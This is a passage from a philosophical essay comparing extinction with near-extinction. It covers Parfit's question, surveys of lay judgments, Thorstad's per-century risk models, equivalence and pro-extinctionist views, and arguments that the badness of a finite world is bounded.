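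Frick's view needs an account of what has to survive. Finneron-Burns notes that Frick raises this question at the end of his paper but gives no positive answer. Mogensen observes that people who want to conserve humanity will naturally define it by its likeness to people today, which would exclude descendants who had become radically alien. Such descendants would be less of a problem for Knutzen's view, because they could presumably still carry on the work.

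Frick and Finneron-Burns both deny that preventing good lives from beginning makes extinction wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek object to this denial in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*. Fanciullo reports that, in another paper, Beard and Kaczmarek argue that extinction would wrong people in the past, who made grave sacrifices for later generations. Those sacrifices would be worthwhile only if the later generations existed and had lives worth living.

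### Whether the extra values are necessary

Fanciullo thinks the welfare of future people is enough to explain why extinction would be bad. He argues that anyone who adds a further value, such as humanity's final value, cannot plausibly say how much it weighs. Frick and the others who add such a value accept that it has limits, and that extinction would be better if every future life would be miserable, with no chance of improvement. Fanciullo assumes they would also prefer extinction if every future life were just barely not worth living, and survival if every life were just barely worth living.

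He then imagines a series of futures between these two, each with one more slightly bad life and one fewer slightly good life than the last. In the middle of the series, the good and bad lives balance exactly. In the next future, total welfare is just below zero, and Fanciullo asks whether survival would still be better than extinction. If it wouldn't, humanity's final value is so small that replacing one slightly good life with a slightly bad one cancels it. If it would, the answer has to change at some later point in the series, and he sees no principled way to say where.

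A defender could say that futures near the middle are neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good, much as neither Einstein nor Bach was clearly the greater genius. Fanciullo replies that this doesn't solve the problem, because the defender must still say where the range of such futures ends.

His argument against a tiny final value is convincing, but his objection that any larger value would be arbitrary is weaker. Suppose humanity's existence is worth 1,000 units of welfare. Then survival stops being better than extinction when total welfare falls to exactly −1,000, even if nobody can discover that threshold. It is similarly hard to say how much danger firefighters should face to save a cathedral, but few people conclude that the cathedral has no value apart from the pleasure it gives.

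Frick's example of miserable lives also bears on whether humanity's value is finite. He says that the reason to ensure survival would presumably be "outweighed or cancelled" if future lives were not worth living. If a finite amount of misery can outweigh humanity's value, that value is finite. If misery cancels it, the value could still be infinite when lives are good, but nothing in Frick's comparison with art and natural wonders suggests that it is.

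### How people answer Parfit's question

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's guess about what most people believe. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. They then asked those who gave the expected ranking whether the difference in badness was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two, and counted those who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

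The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question. One version replaced people with zebras, and another made people sterile instead of killing them. A third asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, and explained that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe and have a long future. The last said that humanity, unless it died out, would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The samples contained 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. The percentages below are the shares of participants who gave the expected ranking.

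| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | Not tested |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | Not tested |
| People die, with a prompt about the long term | 50% | 39% | Not tested |
| People die, with a very good future for survivors | 77% | 67% | 77% |

So Parfit was right about most people's first answer. All the other versions raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad, although the rise for sterility in the American sample was not quite statistically significant. The researchers also questioned 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of these, 86% found extinction uniquely bad without further information, and 95% did when the future would be very good.

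Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The zebra result supports this explanation, since people probably feel less for individual zebras and so notice the loss of the species more easily. The sterility result is harder to interpret. Nobody dies in that version, yet most participants still thought the step to 80% was the larger one. They may have been thinking of the billions of living people who would be unable to have children.

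The large effect of a short prompt suggests that many people had no settled view. Schubert and colleagues caution that the unprompted answers may not reflect people's considered judgments. They found that participants who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is only a correlation, and the prompt may have hinted at the answer the researchers were looking for.

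The experiments also provide little evidence about the size of the gap. Someone who thought the step to extinction was slightly larger gave the same answer as someone who thought it was a million times larger. Participants given the very good future also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so the results don't show how many cared about the missing happy lives and how many about the unfinished work. No survey can establish whether the missing lives are in fact a loss.

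A more recent paper, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), reports that about two-thirds of American participants and 70% of Chinese participants said extinction within a century would be bad, while fewer than one in ten in either country said it would be good. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. The first is close to Knutzen's idea. But when Americans ranked eight priorities for society, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Few of them, then, seem to treat extinction as a loss that outweighs everything else, though some may have ranked it low because they thought it unlikely.

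### If the survivors do not recover

Parfit's comparison depends on whether the survivors of a war that kills 99% of people could rebuild. Bostrom distinguishes three ways they could fail. Civilization could never recover, it could recover and collapse repeatedly, or its recovery could stall before it reaches the highest level of technology it could achieve.

Let q be the chance that the survivors never recover, and suppose for simplicity that this would lose all 10^16 future lives, as extinction would. The expected loss from the 99% war is then 8.1 billion deaths plus q × 10^16 future lives. Extinction would add 82 million deaths and the loss of the (1 − q) × 10^16 future lives that the survivors would have been expected to produce.

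| Chance that survivors never recover | Step to extinction compared with step to near-extinction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 million times as large |
| 1 in a million | 550,000 times as large |
| 1% | 99 times as large |
| 10% | 9 times as large |
| 50% | About equal |

The ratio depends heavily on the chance that near-extinction leads to permanent collapse. If that chance is 1%, the ratio falls from over a million to 99, because 1% of 10^16 lives is a hundred trillion, far more than the 8.1 billion people the war kills. Extinction is as bad as before, but near-extinction is much worse because it now carries a risk of nearly the same loss. If permanent collapse is more likely than recovery, Parfit's ordering reverses, because most of the expected loss comes with the deaths of the first 99% of people.

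There is little direct evidence about q. Jim Holt, reviewing the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books, mentions that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's population, and that Europe had recovered by the sixteenth century. This is encouraging, but the loss was far smaller than 99%. Ord also thinks that New Zealand would probably survive a nuclear winter with most of its technology and institutions intact. The survivors' location and resources may therefore matter more than their number. Eighty-two million people in a few working countries would have much better prospects than the same number scattered across the world in small groups.

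The calculation also overstates the loss from permanent collapse, because people who never rebuilt civilization could still live worthwhile lives. If 82 million people lived in every century for the next billion years, there would be about 8 × 10^14 lives, or 8% of Bostrom's total. Someone who counts lives would then regard permanent collapse as slightly less bad than extinction. For Knutzen, the human project would have failed in both cases.

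### If the danger never passes

Bostrom's 10^16 is the number of people who could live on Earth, but humanity would have to survive for ten million centuries to reach it. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, examines how much future humanity can expect if every century brings some risk of extinction. He begins with a simple model from Ord, in which every century is worth the same amount, v, and carries the same risk, r. A century counts only if humanity survives it. The chance of surviving n centuries in a row is (1 − r)^n, so the expected value of the future is

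V = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …]

Multiplying both sides by (1 − r) gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting the new series from the old one leaves rV = v(1 − r), and so

V = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only 4 centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999. (Holt uses a slightly different convention, which includes the century in which disaster strikes, so a risk of one in six gives him six centuries instead of five.)

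The risk of extinction per century greatly affects Parfit's comparison. Suppose each future century would contain 8.2 billion lives, and the survivors of the 99% war would recover quickly. At a risk of 0.1%, humanity can expect about 8.2 trillion future lives, and the step to extinction is about a thousand times as large as the step to near-extinction. At 20%, humanity can expect only 33 billion, and the step to extinction is about four times as large. Parfit would still be right that the step to extinction is larger, but "very much greater" would be an exaggeration. Humanity could expect ten million centuries only if the risk were about one in ten million per century.

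Thorstad's main concern is the value of prevention. Suppose people can reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, without affecting the risk in later centuries. If humanity survives this century, it gains the century itself and the same expected future afterward, which together are worth

v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r

Reducing the risk from r to (1 − f)r raises the chance of survival by fr. The gain is fr × v/r = fv, which does not depend on r.

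If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points. Survival is worth 5 centuries, so the gain is half a century. If the risk is 0.1% per century, halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by only 0.05 percentage points, but survival is worth 1,000 centuries, so the gain is still half a century. When the risk is higher, people can reduce it by more, but they have less future to save. Even eliminating this century's risk gains no more than v, the value of one century.

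In this model, a higher risk of extinction doesn't make prevention more valuable, though many people assume it does. For equal reductions in percentage points, a higher risk even makes prevention less valuable. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% gains a twentieth of a century, while cutting it from 2% to 1% gains half a century.

Bostrom calculates that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, which is that fraction of the 10^16 lives the future could contain. In Thorstad's model, with 8.2 billion lives per century, the same reduction is worth about 82,000 lives if the risk is 0.1% per century, and about 410 lives if it is 20%. Thorstad's figures are lower because he multiplies by the number of future lives expected given that risk, rather than the number possible.

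This doesn't refute Parfit, since how bad an outcome would be is a separate question from how much people gain by making it less likely. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% per century, extinction is about a thousand times as bad as near-extinction, but halving this century's risk adds only half a century to humanity's expected future, because extinction this century was already unlikely.

Making later centuries more valuable makes the gain from reducing risk enormous only when the risk is already low. Let v be the value of this century. If value grows steadily, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 0.5v when the risk is 20% per century and 50v when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the gains are 4.5v and 49,950v. A lasting reduction in risk doesn't guarantee a large gain either. Cutting a 20%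 risk by a tenth in every century gains about 0.56v, while cutting it by nine-tenths gains 45v.

### If the risk falls later

The best reply to Thorstad is that the danger may be temporary. People have only recently acquired the power to destroy themselves, and they may learn to control it. Following the astronomer Carl Sagan, Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis. He agrees that preventing extinction could still be enormously valuable if the dangerous period were short and the later risk very low.

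Suppose the risk is 20% per century for N centuries and then drops permanently. To reach safety, humanity has to survive all N dangerous centuries, which has a probability of 0.8^N. If N is 2, a 10% cut in this century's risk raises that probability from 64% to 65.6%. With a later risk of 0.01% per century, the safe future is worth 9,999 centuries, and 1.6% of that is 160. Thorstad's calculations for other cases show how quickly the gain shrinks:

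| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

He compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of dying every day. If the danger will last only for the weekend, it makes sense to do a lot to survive. If it will last all year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

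Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough. Those who think it is high now usually blame new technology, and future technology will probably be even more powerful. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, for example by becoming more united. Thorstad replies that several countries each contain at least 5% of the world's population. If one of them united with all the others, its government would care about at most twenty times as many people as before, and he thinks the hypothesis requires a much larger change.

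Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As societies grow richer, additional consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, under certain conditions, the best use of resources eventually drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the danger in this model comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists worry about technology. Governments may also fail to make the best use of resources, because each would prefer others to pay for the world's safety. Some safety measures are themselves dangerous, since technology that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth can also deflect them towards it.

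These are reasonable doubts, but the time of perils hypothesis doesn't have to be probable to make a large difference. If the risk stays at 20% forever, the expected future is worth 4 centuries. If it falls to 0.01% after two centuries, the expected future is worth about 6,400. Someone who gives the hopeful case only a 10% chance, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20%, should average the two:

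0.1 × 6,400 + 0.9 × 4 ≈ 644 centuries

For that person, extinction is still more than 600 times as bad as near-extinction, again assuming that survivors of a war that killed 99% of people would recover quickly. Almost all of the 644 centuries come from the case the person thinks is probably false.

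## The view that extinction adds little to the harm done to those who die

Every estimate of lost centuries and lost lives counts people who would never exist if humanity died out. Some philosophers think that such people lose nothing, because they never exist. If they are right, extinction harms only the people alive at the time. More than eight billion deaths would still be by far the worst disaster in history, but on this view extinction would add little or nothing to the harm of those deaths.

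In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. The difference is like that between dying and being dead, and people can dread either without dreading the other. Views about extinction fall into three groups, depending on how they evaluate Being Extinct. On an equivalence view, it doesn't matter, so extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. On a further-loss view, such as Parfit's, it is an additional evil. On a pro-extinctionist view, it would be better than humanity's continued existence, although most people who think so agree that a violent process would be terrible.

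If a plague killed everyone over a week, all three groups could agree that each death made the disaster worse until the last person died. At that point, the badness would stop rising on an equivalence view, rise sharply on a further-loss view, and fall on a pro-extinctionist view.

### Nobody to deprive

When a woman dies young, her death is bad for her because her life contains less than it would have. But a child who is never conceived has no plans to frustrate and no life that goes worse than it might have. It also isn't clear which child this would be, since a couple who conceive a month later will have a different one. People don't usually grieve for the siblings their parents might have had, and couples who decide not to become parents owe no apology to the children they didn't have. The equivalence view extends this attitude from one couple's unconceived children to everyone's.

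The view also has a practical attraction, because someone who holds it can judge how bad extinction would be without estimating how long humanity would otherwise last.

The argument needs a principle that connects harm to people with the badness of outcomes. *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction* (Da Silva 2015) discusses Parfit's principle that one outcome cannot be worse than another if it would be worse for no one. Da Silva agrees that nobody can harm people who never exist, but he rejects the conclusion. He prefers Jeff McMahan's idea that bringing someone into existence can give that person a "noncomparative" benefit. A good life is good for the person who has it, even though she wouldn't have been worse off without it. If so, a world without such lives lacks something good, although their absence harms no one.

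The whole dispute seems to me to depend on this point, and neither side has an argument that should change the other's view very much.

### Four reasons why extinction might be wrong

Finneron-Burns (2015), in *What We Owe to Future People*, applies T. M. Scanlon's contractualism to human extinction. On this theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A person can reject a principle because of what it would do to her, but not merely because the world would contain less good. Finneron-Burns considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong and asks which could justify rejecting a principle that permits it.

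One reason is that extinction would prevent billions of happy people from being born. She rejects it on both readings. If the complaint belongs to the unborn, it fails because nobody owes a justification to people who will never exist. A complaint that the world would lose value is impersonal, and the theory excludes impersonal complaints.

Finneron-Burns also rejects the loss of intelligent life, civilization and progress as a reason against extinction. She struggles to see its force, because these things seem to her to matter only insofar as they matter to people, and nobody would be left to lament them. The point that nobody would lament them is not very convincing. If a great painting burned in an empty house and nobody ever found out, many people would still call that a loss. But her second answer is that this loss, too, would be impersonal.

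The pain and early deaths of existing people do count, since anyone can reasonably reject a principle that lets others kill or mutilate her. So does psychological harm. Some people would despair because their projects would come to nothing, and others would suffer because someone had stopped them from having children, which would also violate their right to control their own bodies. *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), the article that grew out of this work, gives the same two reasons.

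Finneron-Burns distinguishes people who will exist at some time from people who never will, and she doesn't favor present people over future ones. If humanity continues, people born in 500 years can object to a poisoned planet as strongly as anyone alive today. She can therefore demand great sacrifices for the sake of any later generations without requiring that humanity continue.

Her conclusion is narrower than the equivalence view, however, because it concerns only what is *wrong*. An asteroid has no duties, so it would wrong nobody by killing everyone, though people who could have deflected it and didn't might have acted wrongly. She allows that extinction might be impersonally bad even when no one has done wrong. The equivalence view needs the further premise that outcomes are bad only when they are bad for someone.

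### If everyone chose to have no children

The clearest test is a voluntary version of Schell's sterility case. Suppose everyone alive freely decides not to have children, and nobody regrets the choice. People live out their normal lives, and the last of them dies a little more than a century later.

On an equivalence view, extinction caused by everyone choosing not to have children would be bad only because of any harm to the people who live through it. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick took the opposite view, calling a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". The two sides agree about what happens and how each person's life goes.

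Finneron-Burns thinks nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting a voluntary and harmless extinction. But she thinks it would be wrong for someone to sterilize the whole population painlessly and in secret, even if nobody ever found out, because it would treat people with disrespect. Humanity goes extinct in both cases, so in her view extinction itself can't be what makes the sterilization wrong.

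She also says she struggles to imagine a policy that everyone would accept and that would cause no physical or psychological harm. Among eight billion people, some would surely want children. The last generation would also grow old with nobody younger to produce food or nurse the sick. Benatar, a philosopher who thinks that people should stop having children, suggests that this problem might justify creating some new people so that the population could shrink in stages.

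These difficulties make the case hard to interpret. Someone who finds it disturbing may be reacting to the thought of lonely old people or to a suspicion that the choice wasn't really free, and an equivalence view can accommodate both reactions. But people who set these concerns aside and still find the ending terrible believe, as Schell did, that extinction involves a further loss.

### What the living need from later generations

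If knowing that humanity was about to end would badly affect most people, then extinction could be especially bad even without counting any harm to the unborn. Scheffler gives the best-known argument that it would affect them this way. He asks people to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that something will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects them to feel dismay and to lose confidence in the value of much of what they do.

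To set aside the obvious explanation that their children and friends would die in the disaster, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile. No one dies early or loses a loved one to a catastrophe, yet James's characters lose interest in food, sex, art and nature. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare quotes her description of a world of "lassitude, depression, ill-defined malaise". Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, a review of Scheffler's lectures, suggests that the demoralization might reach even simple pleasures that don't depend on the future.

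Some activities clearly depend on humanity's survival. A cancer researcher may spend forty years on a cure she never expects to see, because she believes others will finish the work and benefit from it. If she learns there will be no others, she loses her reason to continue. People don't usually react this way to the certainty of their own deaths, and Scheffler infers that in some respects the survival of strangers matters more to us than our own.

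This gives the last step to extinction an importance that counting deaths does not. After a war that killed 99% of people, a survivor could still teach, plant an orchard or write down what she knew for those who came later. If the survivors were sterile, much of this would lose its point. This added harm would fall on people who exist, so an equivalence view can count it. Torres holds that catastrophes that cause extinction differ in kind, not just degree, from those that don't. The despair of people who know they are the last would be one such difference.

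But much of this harm depends on people knowing what is coming. If a sudden disaster killed everyone in their sleep, nobody would be demoralized beforehand. Some projects would still fail, including the researcher's, and one might think her life went worse because her work was wasted. But the loss would be far smaller than in James's novel, where a whole generation lives for decades knowing that extinction is coming. Scheffler's argument therefore applies best to slow extinctions that people can foresee.

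It is also uncertain whether people would react as he predicts. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, objects that in *The Children of Men* the present generation will die *and* no other will follow, so horror at the combination can't show which of the two is worse. He recommends that philosophers turn to social science, because the question is empirical. Everyday life offers some evidence, since people who accept what physicists expect of the distant universe already believe that humanity will end, yet they carry on with their work. Finneron-Burns calls it extreme to think that all pleasure would disappear, but finds it plausible that most people would lose some of their motivation and joy. This weaker prediction is enough to make extinction somewhat special, though probably not a million times worse than near-extinction.

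### Whether the end of humanity would be an improvement

Pro-extinctionists also refuse to count missing happiness as a loss, but they do count the suffering that extinction would prevent. Benatar argues for an asymmetry between pleasure and pain, on which the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to benefit from it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone exists who misses out on it. Since every life contains some pain, he thinks that coming into existence has a disadvantage for everyone and no advantage compared with never existing. He concludes that it would be better if there were no more people or other conscious life.

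Mogensen finds a flaw in this reasoning that remains even if one grants the asymmetry. He compares three possibilities for a man called Csaba, whose life would have two periods:

| Possibility | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Csaba never exists | None | None |
| A mild life without pain | 1 | 1 |
| A happier life with some pain | 5 | −1 |

Benatar accepts that a mild life with no pain would be no worse for Csaba than never existing. But the life with some pain seems better than the mild one, because the great happiness of the first period more than makes up for the slight suffering of the second. If so, the life with some pain can't be worse than never existing either. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would apparently have to deny that it can ever be worth going through pain for greater happiness later, which would imply that most visits to the dentist are irrational.

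A different argument for extinction is based on the harm humans do to other animals. The philosopher Paul Taylor wrote that the community of living things would probably greet our disappearance with "a hearty 'Good riddance!'" Todd May, also a philosopher, argues that we should take the idea seriously because humans torment so many animals and will probably torment more. American farms alone produced nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007, and many writers think these birds would have been better off never living.

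The main reply is that the total effect on animals is much harder to judge than the cruelty of particular farms. Mogensen cites an assessment by Norwood and Lusk, who conclude that meat chickens have lives worth living because they have ample food and water and only about 5% die before slaughter. Others strongly disagree. Populations of wild land vertebrates have shrunk by an average of 28% in forty years, but this harms wild animals overall only if their lives are usually good, and many species produce vast numbers of young that starve or are eaten almost at once. If most wild lives are bad, human extinction might increase suffering by letting those populations recover. In the very long run, humans may also be the only species able to protect the rest of life as the Sun grows brighter.

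None of this excuses the treatment of farmed animals, but someone who wants humans to go extinct for their sake must be confident both that humans won't reform and that a wild planet would be better. There is little reason to be confident of either.

### Happy lives and miserable lives

May's argument concerns animals that haven't yet been born, and this exposes the most serious difficulty for the equivalence view. Suppose a couple know that any child they conceive will live for a few years in constant agony. Almost everyone thinks this is a powerful reason not to conceive. But if never being born deprives a happy child of nothing, then it also spares a miserable child nothing, and by this reasoning the agony would give the couple no reason not to conceive.

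Ignoring both the misery and the happiness of possible future people leads to absurd results. Da Silva asks us to choose between extinction now and a million years of lives not worth living, and thinks it implausible to deny that extinction would be better. Someone who ignored those future lives would have no reason to agree. But if we count both misery and happiness, extinction again involves a loss beyond the harm to those who die. So defenders of the equivalence view usually want an asymmetry, on which future misery counts against creating people but future happiness doesn't count in favor.

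The asymmetry seems to imply pro-extinctionism. The philosopher Nils Holtug has argued that if humanity continues, at least a few of the billions of new people will be miserable. Their misery would count against continuing, while everyone else's happiness would not count in favor of it, so it would be better for humanity to go extinct.

One defense is that a miserable child has a complaint against the parents who created it, whereas nobody has a complaint if parents decline to create a happy child. Finneron-Burns develops this idea within contractualism and defends a principle against knowingly creating a child with a very bad life when avoiding it would impose only a minor or moderate burden on the parents. Ordinary parents don't break this principle, because they reasonably expect their children to have decent lives. That partly answers Holtug, although humanity as a whole knows that some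 of its children will be miserable, even if no particular couple knows this about theirs.

Her account of happy children is less consistent. When she discusses procreation, she says that a child's good life is a reason to create it, but that the burdens on the parents outweigh this reason. Yet when she discusses extinction, she excludes the reasons of possible people entirely. If a child's good life counts at all, parents who would welcome a child have one more reason to have one. This would not oblige them to do so, but it weakens the claim that the unborn are irrelevant.

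Mogensen offers a different defense. He rejects Holtug's assumption that something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall. His example compares three worlds, using numbers for how well each person's life goes. Any life above zero is worth living.

| World | Existing person | First newcomer | Second newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No newcomers | 5 | None | None |
| Two modest lives | 5 | 1 | 1 |
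| One bad life and one good | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Under the asymmetry, adding lives worth living makes a world neither better nor worse, so a world with no newcomers is not better than a world with two modest lives. A world with one bad life and one good one is plausibly better than the world with two modest lives, because one newcomer gains 4 while the other loses only 2. If having no newcomers were better than having one bad life and one good one, it would also be better than having two modest lives, which contradicts the asymmetry. So adding a miserable life together with a happy one need not make the world worse, and Holtug's conclusion doesn't follow.

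The happy life is here what the philosopher John Broome calls a "greedy" neutral thing, one that can cancel out something bad. Unfortunately, it can also cancel out something good. Suppose again that there is one person at 5, and that having a successor would raise her to 6 and give the successor a life worth 1. The asymmetry implies that this would be no improvement, even though she gains and the newcomer has a life worth living. A world in which both have 5 would be better than the world with 6 and 1, because it is more equal and happier in total. But on the asymmetry, the world in which both have 5 is no better than the one where she is alone at 5, so the world with 6 and 1 is no better either.

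This is a problem for anyone who wants to combine the asymmetry with Scheffler's argument that later generations make life better for people who are already here, as the successor does in this example. If greedy neutrality can cancel that gain, extinction might not be worse than survival even when it demoralizes everyone alive. The defense keeps the asymmetry from implying that we should choose extinction, but it also makes it harder to explain why extinction would be bad.

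### A limit that the future cannot raise

If only people who exist at some time can be harmed, the total harm of extinction can't exceed N × L, where N is the number of people alive during it and L is the most that any one of them could lose through suffering, despair and early death. The total is therefore finite if L is finite.

If 8.2 billion people died and lost an average of 40 good years each, the total loss would be 328 billion years of life. The future lives in Bostrom's count would contain about three million times as many years, but on an equivalence view they have no effect on how bad extinction would be. Even if humanity would otherwise have lasted forever, the loss would still be 328 billion years, plus any suffering during the extinction. On this view, neither Schell's unborn generations nor the harm that Taleb and colleagues add up over endless time can make the loss infinite.

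A slow extinction could involve more people, because N would include everyone born during the decline. N might also include the dead. In *Do We Owe the Past a Future*, Kaczmarek and Beard (2022) defend their claim that extinction can wrong past people, which Finneron-Burns had doubted. But only finitely many people have ever lived, so counting them raises the limit on the harm but leaves it finite. The harm could become infinite only if a single person could lose infinitely much. In that case one death might already be infinitely bad, and extinction would not stand out for being so.

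Benefits can also outweigh a limited loss. Da Silva notes that on a strict version of this view, extinction is bad only if existing people lose more from it than they gain. Suppose everyone alive could trade their remaining 40 years for 20 years worth 50 ordinary ones, but humanity would end with them. The trade would benefit everyone whose interests count on this view. Many people will see this as a reason to reject the view, while its defenders can reply that the trade makes nobody worse off.

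A permanent tyranny is also a terminal outcome, but the size of the present population doesn't limit its harm if future misery counts, as the asymmetry holds. Someone who accepts both the equivalence view and the asymmetry should therefore fear a sufficiently long and miserable future more than extinction, however many people extinction would kill.

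## The view that nothing in a finite world can be infinitely bad

Defenders of the equivalence view can put a limit on the badness of extinction because they leave out everyone who would have been born later. On another argument, extinction is a finite loss even if every future life is counted in full. A finite world contains only so many beings, each of whom lives only so long and can feel only so much, and finitely many finite amounts always add up to a finite total.

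### Adding up a finite world

The argument needs three premises. Only finitely many beings will ever live, each will live for a finite time, and there is a maximum intensity that no feeling can exceed. If N is the number of beings, T is the longest that any of them lives and M is the maximum intensity, the total suffering in the world is at most

N × T × M

which is finite because all three numbers are.

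Suppose that ten billion people are alive on Earth at any time for the next billion years. That makes 10^10 × 10^9 = 10^19 person-years, ten times as many as in Bostrom's 10^16 lives of a century each. Let W be the badness of the worst year a person could possibly have. If every one of those years were that bad, the total would be 10^19 × W, and no such history could contain more suffering. This limit is finite as long as W is finite, even if nobody knows the value of W.

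Much of the badness of extinction comes from the good years it removes, and the same reasoning limits their total value. If B is the value of the best possible year, extinction tomorrow could remove at most 10^19 × B. The largest difference anything could make to humanity's future on Earth, by changing every year from the best possible to the worst possible, is 10^19 × (B + W). Since this limit is the same for every possible history, badness here is bounded as well as finite. Counting other animals would raise the limit enormously, but it would still be finite, because only a finite number of animals, even insects, could live on Earth in a billion years.

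Ng (1991), in *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious on measures that may involve our destruction?*, used similar reasoning to ask how people should treat nuclear power, genetic engineering and other things that might affect human survival. By "extremely cautious" he meant refusing to do anything that may reduce the chance of survival. He argued that whether people should go that far depends on whether humanity's expected welfare is infinite. If it is, weighing present people's welfare against that of later generations leads to a paradox, because, as in Schell's analogy, a fraction of infinity is still infinite. Ng thought that limits on population and on average welfare pointed to a finite total. He thought the possibility that people might one day transform themselves, perhaps by genetic engineering, raises the expected total enormously but leaves it finite.

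The argument depends most on the premise that intensity has a maximum. Food and space limit how many people can live on Earth, and the aging Sun limits how long Earth stays habitable, but nothing so obvious limits how bad a moment can feel. Without a maximum, suffering could be infinite in a finite time even if every feeling had a finite intensity. Imagine a pain with an intensity of 2 for half an hour, 4 for the next quarter of an hour, 8 for the next eighth, and so on. Each stretch adds the same amount of suffering (2 × 1/2 = 1, 4 × 1/4 = 1), and infinitely many stretches fit into a single hour, so the total is infinite. A maximum intensity rules this out because the pain could not keep doubling.

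The best support for a maximum is that feelings depend on brains, which have a limited number of cells and limited energy. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, also cite a result from quantum mechanics that limits how fast any physical system can change from one distinguishable state to another. If a brain can't pass through infinitely many states in an hour, it can't produce the doubling pain.

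But physical limits on what a brain can do don't necessarily limit how bad its experiences can be. Someone could accept those limits and still hold that a minute of the worst possible agony is infinitely bad. People's behavior suggests that ordinary pain is not infinitely bad, since they accept a sharp pain at the dentist's to avoid a duller one that would last for weeks. Their behavior is weaker evidence about extremes that hardly anyone has experienced.

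The argument also covers only what people and animals feel. Frick thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake, and Knutzen thinks humanity's unfinished work matters. A limit on feelings doesn't limit either of these values, because neither is a sum of feelings.

### Counting the possible arrangements

Sandberg and Manheim's argument covers these other values too. They call one state of the world more valuable than another if someone would choose it over the other, whether the reason is pleasure, justice or the survival of science. They then argue that the part of the world people can affect has only finitely many possible states. A finite list always has a worst member, which one could find by comparing the first two states, keeping the worse one, comparing that with the third, and so on.

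The physics behind this concerns information. One bit is a choice between two possibilities, so three bits can distinguish 8 arrangements, ten bits can distinguish 1,024, and n bits can distinguish 2^n. Physicists generally agree that a region of limited size and energy can hold only a limited number of bits. According to a limit that Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981, the information inside a sphere with radius R and energy E is at most

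2πRE / ħc

where c is the speed of light and ħ is a constant from quantum mechanics. Roughly speaking, packing more information into the same space takes more energy. Energy has gravity, and with enough of it the region collapses into a black hole. Sandberg and Manheim report that nobody has found a counterexample despite much effort.

They give several figures, to which the table adds one for the Earth, calculated from the same formula.

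| Region | Method | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | One bit per atom, with all ordinary matter turned into carbon | 9.3 × 10^66 |
| Earth | Bekenstein's limit | About 10^75 |
| Milky Way | Bekenstein's limit | 2.5 × 10^106 |
| Reachable universe | Bekenstein's limit | 8.3 × 10^121 |
| Milky Way | 10^66 bits in every cubic centimeter | 10^134 |

Their main argument uses the last figure, 10^134 bits. The galaxy could then be in any of 2^(10^134) states, a number with about 3 × 10^133 digits.

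The estimate for one galaxy exceeds the estimate for the whole reachable universe because the two use different methods. The limit behind the figure of 10^66 bits per cubic centimeter depends on a region's surface area, which grows more slowly than its volume, so multiplying that figure by the volume of a galaxy gives far too high a total. Applied to the surface of the whole galaxy, the same limit allows only about 10^112 bits. The overestimate does not affect the argument, which requires only that the number be finite.

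A finite number of states doesn't guarantee a finite total if value adds up over time. A world that repeated the same pleasant day forever would need only one day's worth of states, but its total value would be infinite. So the argument also needs a limit on time. If the world passes through finitely many states in a finite number of steps, there are only finitely many possible histories, and one of them is the worst.

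### A worst outcome could still be infinitely bad

Suppose a world has only three possible outcomes: a headache, near-extinction and extinction. One person scores their badness as 1, 100 and 1,000, and another scores it as 1, 100 and infinity. Extinction is the worst outcome on both lists. A finite list of outcomes must have a worst one, but that outcome has to be finitely bad only if every score must be a real number, which infinity is not. People who call extinction an infinite loss reject that requirement.

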